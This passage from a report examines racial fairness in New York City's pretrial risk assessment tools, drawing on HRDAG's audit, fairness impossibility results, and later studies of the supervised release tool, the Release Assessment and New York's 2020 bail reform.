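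In the third row, the tool flags far fewer of the people in group B who will be re-arrested. Chouldechova calculated that, with equal PPVs, lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for White defendants would make it miss about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, up from 28 percent. In the last row, a "high" rating means a 17 percent chance of re-arrest in one group and a 25 percent chance in the other, so predictive parity fails.

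In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score across groups for people who were re-arrested, and the same average score across groups for people who were not. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The proof does not depend on how anyone produces the scores, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk without a tool.

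New York's tool fell between the designs in the table. Black defendants had both a higher re-arrest rate within the "high" category and a higher false positive rate than White defendants. Moving the tool towards predictive parity would have widened the gaps in false positive rates and in the share of defendants rated "high". MOCJ could have raised the cut-off for White defendants, so that only the riskier ones stayed in the "high" category. But fewer White defendants would then have been rated "high", and their false positive rate would have fallen further below the Black rate. Lowering the cut-off for Black defendants would have reduced the re-arrest rate in their "high" category, but only by adding more people to it, most of whom would not have been re-arrested.

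Another study of New York defendants suggests that redesigning the tool would not have removed the gap in false positives. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues (2019) built a nine-factor tool purely for research and applied it to more than 175,000 people arrested in the city in 2015. Its AUC was higher than that of CJA's tool, between 0.72 and 0.74 for each group. Within its top risk category, 70 to 72 percent of each group had a new arrest within two years. Yet when the researchers counted the top two categories as high risk, the false positive rates were 23 percent for Black, 17 percent for Hispanic and 10 percent for White defendants, so the Black rate was again about twice the White rate. The base rates were 43, 34 and 26 percent, much higher than in CJA's data because the study counted any new arrest over a longer period.

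Picard and colleagues reject separate cut-offs for each race because courts would have to decide which race a defendant belongs to, and the practice would probably violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They propose limiting how many people can be jailed because of a high score, which reduces the harm of false positives without equalising false positive rates across races.

### Bias against whom

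The same ratings and cut-offs failed two fairness measures in opposite directions. White defendants rated "high" were less likely to have a felony re-arrest than Black defendants with the same rating, yet both groups lost access to the programme. Lum and Shah note that one could read this as bias against White people. But Black defendants who would have had no felony re-arrest were about twice as likely as similar White defendants to lose access, which one could read as bias against Black people.

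Lum and Shah suggest a possible defence of the failure of predictive parity. If over-policing has inflated the re-arrest rates of Black and Hispanic people, grouping them with White defendants who have slightly lower re-arrest rates could correct for it. This defence works only if the correction roughly matches the size of the bias. If 25 percent of one group and 17 percent of another were re-arrested, the police would have to be about one and a half times as likely to arrest an offender in the first group for the rating to mean the same thing in both. Nobody has measured that ratio for the mix of felonies in CJA's data. There is also no sign that CJA intended such a correction, since it does not mention trading one kind of fairness for another in its methodology report.

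The gap in false positives is weak evidence that the scoring was faulty. Any tool that treats equal risks alike will tend to produce such a gap when base rates differ, and Picard and colleagues say that the disparity in their results does not suggest bias in the tool. But the gap does affect how much harm mistakes do to each group. Chouldechova shows that if a high rating brings a fixed penalty, then among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups is the penalty multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. Here the penalty was exclusion from supervised release. If applied to everyone in CJA's data, the rule would have excluded 7 of every 100 Black defendants without a felony re-arrest and 3 of every 100 such White defendants. In practice, programme staff scored only a small share of defendants, and the gap among those people could have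 been larger or smaller.

### Ciccolini's test of the same tool

Ciccolini had tested the tool a year earlier on clients of the Legal Aid Society, which represented 44 to 75 percent of defendants, depending on the borough. She started with 5,823 people arraigned in the first half of December 2015 and calculated their scores from criminal records and CJA interview forms. Only 1,012 of them (17 percent) had complete data, and her racial comparisons cover 973. She describes a two-year follow-up but says the re-arrest data end in January 2017, only about 13 months after the arraignments, so either the follow-up length or the end date may be a misprint.

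She found no significant racial difference in AUC for felony re-arrest, which agrees with Lum and Shah's result on accuracy equity. However, her estimates were 0.765 for White and 0.673 for Black defendants, while in CJA's data White defendants had the lowest AUC. The difference in her sample was close to significant for felony re-arrest (*p* = 0.07) and clearly significant for re-arrest on any charge. Her "White" and "Black" groups include Hispanic people, whom the HRDAG researchers counted separately.

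Her error rates also differed in the opposite direction. With scores of 5 or more counted as high, the false positive rate was about 7 percent for White defendants and 5 percent for Black defendants. But only 37 White and 33 Black defendants scored that high, so a few different cases could have reversed the order. CJA's data are much better evidence on this point.

Black defendants had higher average scores in her sample, −4.94 compared with −5.78 for White defendants. The gap is statistically significant but small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and came mostly from the low scores of White Hispanic defendants. Among non-Hispanic people, the averages were −5.03 for Black and −5.21 for White defendants, which is not a significant difference. Ciccolini found a larger gap when she analysed the counts for 81,734 people in CJA's unpublished 2015 report. Non-Hispanic Black defendants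 averaged 2.69 on the 1-to-5 scale of risk categories, and non-Hispanic White defendants averaged 2.13.

When Ciccolini refitted CJA's model to her own data, only one of the eight factors, a previous arrest, remained a significant predictor of felony re-arrest. She concludes that the tool predicts police activity rather than crime, but her sample was too small to show that the other seven factors did not matter. It contained about 80 people with a felony re-arrest, compared with about 3,200 in CJA's data, so the standard errors of the weights (the typical size of chance errors) should be about six times as large. The weight for a felony conviction was roughly three times its standard error in CJA's full data, but the same weight would be only about half its standard error in her sample. She would probably not have found it significant even if nothing had changed since 2009.

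She also built a model that used only the number of previous arrests. Its AUC was 0.70, almost the same as the tool's 0.71 in her sample, and it outperformed models that used only convictions. She had too little data to set some aside for testing, so the 0.70 may overstate the simpler model's accuracy. Still, this result is stronger evidence than the refitted weights that much of the predictive power came from arrest history. But a long arrest record can result from heavy policing as well as frequent offending, and the result cannot separate the two.

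## HRDAG's position on risk assessment in bail reform

HRDAG has repeatedly criticised pretrial risk assessment tools, but there is no sign that it has asked courts to abolish them. On its web page about the tools, HRDAG argues that they can carry racial disparities from policing into court, that judges often rely too heavily on the scores, and that a score does not help a defendant who is homeless or addicted. It warns that the tools could punish poverty much as cash bail does, but does not propose a replacement.

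HRDAG supports much of this argument with *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2019), a primer by Desmarais and Lowder for judges and lawyers. Lum belonged to the project group that reviewed drafts, and Shah gave feedback, but Desmarais and Lowder take sole responsibility for the content. They are more favourable to the tools than HRDAG is, but take no position on whether bail reform should include them. They report that validated tools estimate risk more accurately, on average, than people relying on their own judgement, but warn that many validation studies fall short of the field's standards and that few researchers have tested how adopting a tool affects detention or racial gaps.

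HRDAG's 2019 post *Primer to Inform Discussions about Bail Reform*, which announced the primer, lists seven "key take-aways". Three are headings from the primer's section on common objections, which Desmarais and Lowder state in order to answer. Readers of HRDAG's website could therefore easily mistake the primer for an attack on the tools.

| "Take-away" in HRDAG's post | Desmarais and Lowder's answer |
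|---|---|
| The tools will fail to achieve the aims of bail reform and may frustrate them | Existing research neither supports nor refutes this |
| The tools are too simplistic | They summarise the strongest predictors and leave the rest of the case to the court |
| The tools have limited use in managing risk | True, because a score does not explain why someone might fail or what would help |

HRDAG's stronger arguments come from its own research, which includes the New York audit and the San Francisco study of inflated booking charges. That research also weakens the case for cash bail. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes* (2017), by Lum, Erwin Ma and Mike Baiocchi, examined whether setting bail changes how cases end for poor defendants in New York. HRDAG links to a later article about this work titled "How Causal Analysis Confirmed Impact of Cash Bail on Verdicts". Bail probably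 affects verdicts because people in jail often plead guilty to get out sooner.

After moving to the University of Pennsylvania, Lum set out a more constructive view in *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Chouldechova and Lum 2020). She and Chouldechova doubted that more data or more complex models would improve predictions much, because arrests and missed court dates are partly random. They saw more promise in estimating a person's risk under different conditions of release. For example, a defendant might have a 25 percent chance of missing court if released without reminders, but a 10 percent chance with text reminders. A conventional tool gives one number, which might persuade a judge to set bail, whereas both numbers would show the judge that a cheap and harmless remedy is available. Chouldechova and Lum proposed redesigning the tools and then studying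 whether the new versions reduce detention and racial disparities. The brief is not an HRDAG publication, although Shah compiled background material for it.

### The case for keeping the tools

The main argument for risk assessment is that judges without a tool are also biased and inconsistent. In New York, Arnold and colleagues found that judges released White defendants more often than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. An audit that finds a tool unfair therefore does not show that removing the tool would make decisions fairer.

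Picard and colleagues used their research tool to simulate alternatives to the decisions New York judges made in 2015. The table gives the share of each group detained under three rules.

| Rule | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Detain everyone in the highest risk category | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Detain people with a violent felony or domestic violence charge who are also in the top two risk categories | 13% | 14% | 13% |

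Relying on the score alone would have reduced detention for every group, but Black defendants would have been 2.2 times as likely as White defendants to be detained, up from 1.4 times. Combining the score with the charge appears to halve detention and remove the racial gap. Picard and colleagues conclude that courts should limit how they use the tools rather than abandon them.

However, their figures for the combined rule are inconsistent. They report that it would detain 14 percent of White defendants who had no re-arrest, but only 10 percent of those defendants were in the top two risk categories, and the rule should detain nobody outside those categories. Either the published rates or the description of the rule must be wrong, so this part of the simulation only weakly supports their conclusion.

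Evidence from courts that have adopted tools is mixed. *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, an analysis of more than 650,000 federal cases from 2004 to 2024, found that racial disparities in detention recommendations fell by 75 percent, with a lasting drop after the federal system fully adopted its risk tool in 2011. But a comparison over time cannot easily separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes, and the study measured recommendations rather than judges' decisions. Desmarais and Lowder describe a statewide evaluation in which release rates rose after courts adopted a tool, but the gains wore off within a few years.

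### The case for reform without them

In 2018 more than 120 civil rights organisations called on courts to stop using pretrial risk assessment, end money bail and release most accused people. Robinson and Koepke (2019) explain the reasoning in *Civil Rights and Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*. They worked at Upturn, a research and advocacy group, and wrote for the same MacArthur Foundation project as Desmarais and Lowder.

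Like HRDAG, Robinson and Koepke object that arrest records reflect police decisions and that the choice of who counts as "high risk" is political. They add that most tools predict any missed court date or any arrest, when a judge needs to know whether a defendant will flee or hurt someone. Many people miss court because of a late bus or a lack of childcare, which reminders and practical help can address. Robinson and Koepke also fear that adopting a tool uses up money and political energy that could go towards larger reforms.

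These advocates want to replace scores with simple rules that release most people automatically. Courts would hold a hearing on conditions for most of the others, and prosecutors could seek detention only in a small set of cases, at a further hearing with stronger safeguards. New York groups made a related argument before the state's reform. In the Bronx Defenders' *Letter from Community & Advocacy Groups to Governor Cuomo about Bail Reform* (2017), they opposed letting judges consider dangerousness and warned against introducing actuarial tools to measure it.

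Simple rules can have unequal effects too. Picard and colleagues simulated a rule that used no risk score and detained everyone in New York charged with a violent felony or domestic violence. It detained 21 percent of Black defendants and 15 percent of White defendants. The advocates' plan would probably detain fewer people, because a charge would only make someone eligible for a detention hearing. But the racial gap would depend on prosecutors and judges, whose discretion the tools were supposed to restrain.

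HRDAG's findings support the advocates' criticism of the data but do not settle this disagreement. HRDAG compared the supervised release tool with standards of fairness, not with the decisions that judges or simple rules would have produced for the same people.

### What New York changed

New York's reform combined elements of both positions. In January 2020 the state ended bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, a rule based on the charge rather than a risk score. The city kept a risk assessment, but one that predicts whether people will return to court.

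Supervised release dropped all eligibility restrictions in December 2019, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *Supervised Release Five Years Later* (2021), so a high re-arrest score no longer kept anyone out. HRDAG had published its audit two months earlier, but there is no evidence that the audit caused the change. The legislature had passed the bail law in April 2019, and MOCJ had raised the threshold for a "high" score in June.

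The re-arrest tool also appears to have lost its influence over how closely staff supervised people. *Supervised Release in Post-Reform New York* (Lu and Rempel, 2022) reports that the city created five levels of supervision and assigned people to them based on charge severity and an assessment of how likely they were to attend court. The lowest level required a monthly phone call and the highest a weekly in-person meeting. The Center for Court Innovation describes the same two criteria and adds that judges could order a different level. Neither account mentions a re-arrest score.

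### Whether people rated "high" would have benefited

Lum and Shah end their report by asking whether the people the tool excluded might have benefited from supervised release. The best evidence comes from Skemer and colleagues, who used a regression discontinuity design to compare defendants just below and just above the old cut-off between 4 and 5 points. The two groups were much alike, but only those below the cut-off could enter the programme, so any sudden difference in outcomes at the cut-off is probably an effect of the programme.

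Enrolment sharply reduced bail and detention. It also doubled the time people spent in the community with an open case, but they were not significantly more likely to be arrested again within nine months or to miss court. Fewer of them were convicted, and more had their cases dismissed. The effects on bail, detention, missed court dates and felony arrests did not differ meaningfully by race.

These results suggest that people who scored 5 or 6 could have joined without a large increase in arrests, since they closely resembled the participants just below the cutoff. The results are much weaker evidence about someone who scored 15. A separate track for 16- to 19-year-olds with high scores or certain violent felony charges provides some evidence on higher scorers. The Center for Court Innovation reports a court attendance rate of 95 percent for this track, but without a comparison group.

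Supervised release did not always benefit defendants. At the cut-off, it replaced release without conditions about as often as it replaced bail. A high score made defendants ineligible for the programme, which harmed those who then faced bail but spared others months of check-ins. This makes the racial gap that HRDAG found in false positives harder to interpret, because the harm from a mistaken "high" rating depended on what the judge chose instead of supervised release.

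The June 2019 expansion had similarly mixed effects. A Center for Court Innovation evaluation, published by the CUNY Institute for State and Local Governance, compared actual rates with forecasts based on the earlier trend. The table gives the rates per 1,000 people who could have received each outcome.

| Outcome | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment in supervised release | 39 | 78 |
| Detention, all cases | 160 | 161 |
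| Detention, non-violent felonies | 322 | 261 |
| Detention, misdemeanours | 72 | 78 |

Enrolment doubled, but detention fell only for non-violent felonies. Many of the new participants charged with misdemeanours were probably people whom judges would previously have released without conditions. The higher threshold cannot explain all of this, because the city also opened the youth track and stopped requiring a verified contact. The figures run to March 2020, so they include the first months in which everyone was eligible.

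### The Release Assessment and race

CJA introduced its updated Release Assessment in November 2019. Peterson (2020), in *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, explains that everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each of eight factors that applies to them. Six of the factors concern criminal history and two concern ties to the community. The score and the charge together lead to one of three recommendations: for release without conditions, "consider all options", or against release without conditions.

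Researchers built the Release Assessment using data on more than 1.6 million arrests between 2009 and 2015. Robinson and Koepke object that these data cover years of unconstitutional policing. The objection is weaker here than against the supervised release tool, because the Release Assessment does not predict arrests. Biased policing can still affect a person's score through their criminal history.

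The developers set out to narrow racial gaps, an aim included in the subtitle of Luminosity & the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York's *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (2020). Peterson found that in its first four months, the tool recommended release without conditions for 83.9 percent of Black, 83.5 percent of White and 85.8 percent of Hispanic defendants. He counted Black Hispanic people as Black.

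In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of cases overall, and in 87 percent of cases with Black defendants, 88 percent with Hispanic defendants and 85 percent with White defendants. By the standard of demographic parity, it did far better than the supervised release tool. But similar recommendation rates do not show whether, among people who would have returned to court, the tool made mistakes equally often for each race.

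When the tool recommended release without conditions in violent felony cases, judges granted it to 43 percent of White defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 26 percent of Black defendants. After Goh and colleagues accounted for other differences, such as criminal history and housing, the gap between Black and White defendants fell from 17 to 9 percentage points. Facts that CJA did not record could explain some of the remaining gap.

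Supporters of risk assessment can use this result to argue that judges would treat people more equally if they followed the tool. Opponents can reply that a court can have a fairly balanced tool for years and still produce unequal outcomes. The figures also fit poorly with HRDAG's warning that judges rely on scores too heavily. When the tool recommended release without conditions in violent felony cases, judges granted it only 30 percent of the time. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had rejected the recommendations or never looked at them.

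### What state law requires

Section 510.45 of New York's Criminal Procedure Law, published in the New York State Senate's *Pretrial services agencies* (2020), now requires counties to design and use any tool that informs release decisions so that its results are "free from discrimination" by race, sex, national origin or other protected characteristics. The law also requires regular validation, and anyone can request the validation studies and the underlying data, with details that identify defendants removed.

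The legislature did not say how to measure discrimination, and whether the old supervised release tool would have passed depends on the measure. If the law only forbids using race as a factor or setting different cut-offs by race, the tool would have passed. If the law requires equal accuracy, the tool would have passed on AUC and failed on predictive parity. It would also have failed a requirement for equal false positive rates. The law cannot require every measure at once, because predictive parity and equal error rates conflict.

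The word "results" fits demographic parity best, since a tool's results are its scores and recommendations. But the Release Assessment would have difficulty meeting a strict version of that standard, because it recommended release without conditions for 91 percent of women and 86 percent of men. The law covers sex as well as race, and this gap is larger than any of the tool's gaps between Black, Hispanic and White defendants. A court would probably have to allow some differences in recommendations that reflect real differences in court attendance. It would also have to decide whether a tool's use includes how judges act on the recommendations, since the racial gaps in judges' decisions are much wider.

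The Release Assessment is still in use. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency (CJA) updated the attendance data behind it in March 2026 (*Updating the Data*, 2026). A bill in the New York State Senate for the 2025–26 session would have the state create a tool that assesses both flight risk and "safety risk" and recommends whether to detain, set bail or release. If that tool used re-arrest to measure safety, it would have the same problem with arrest data that HRDAG found in the supervised release tool.
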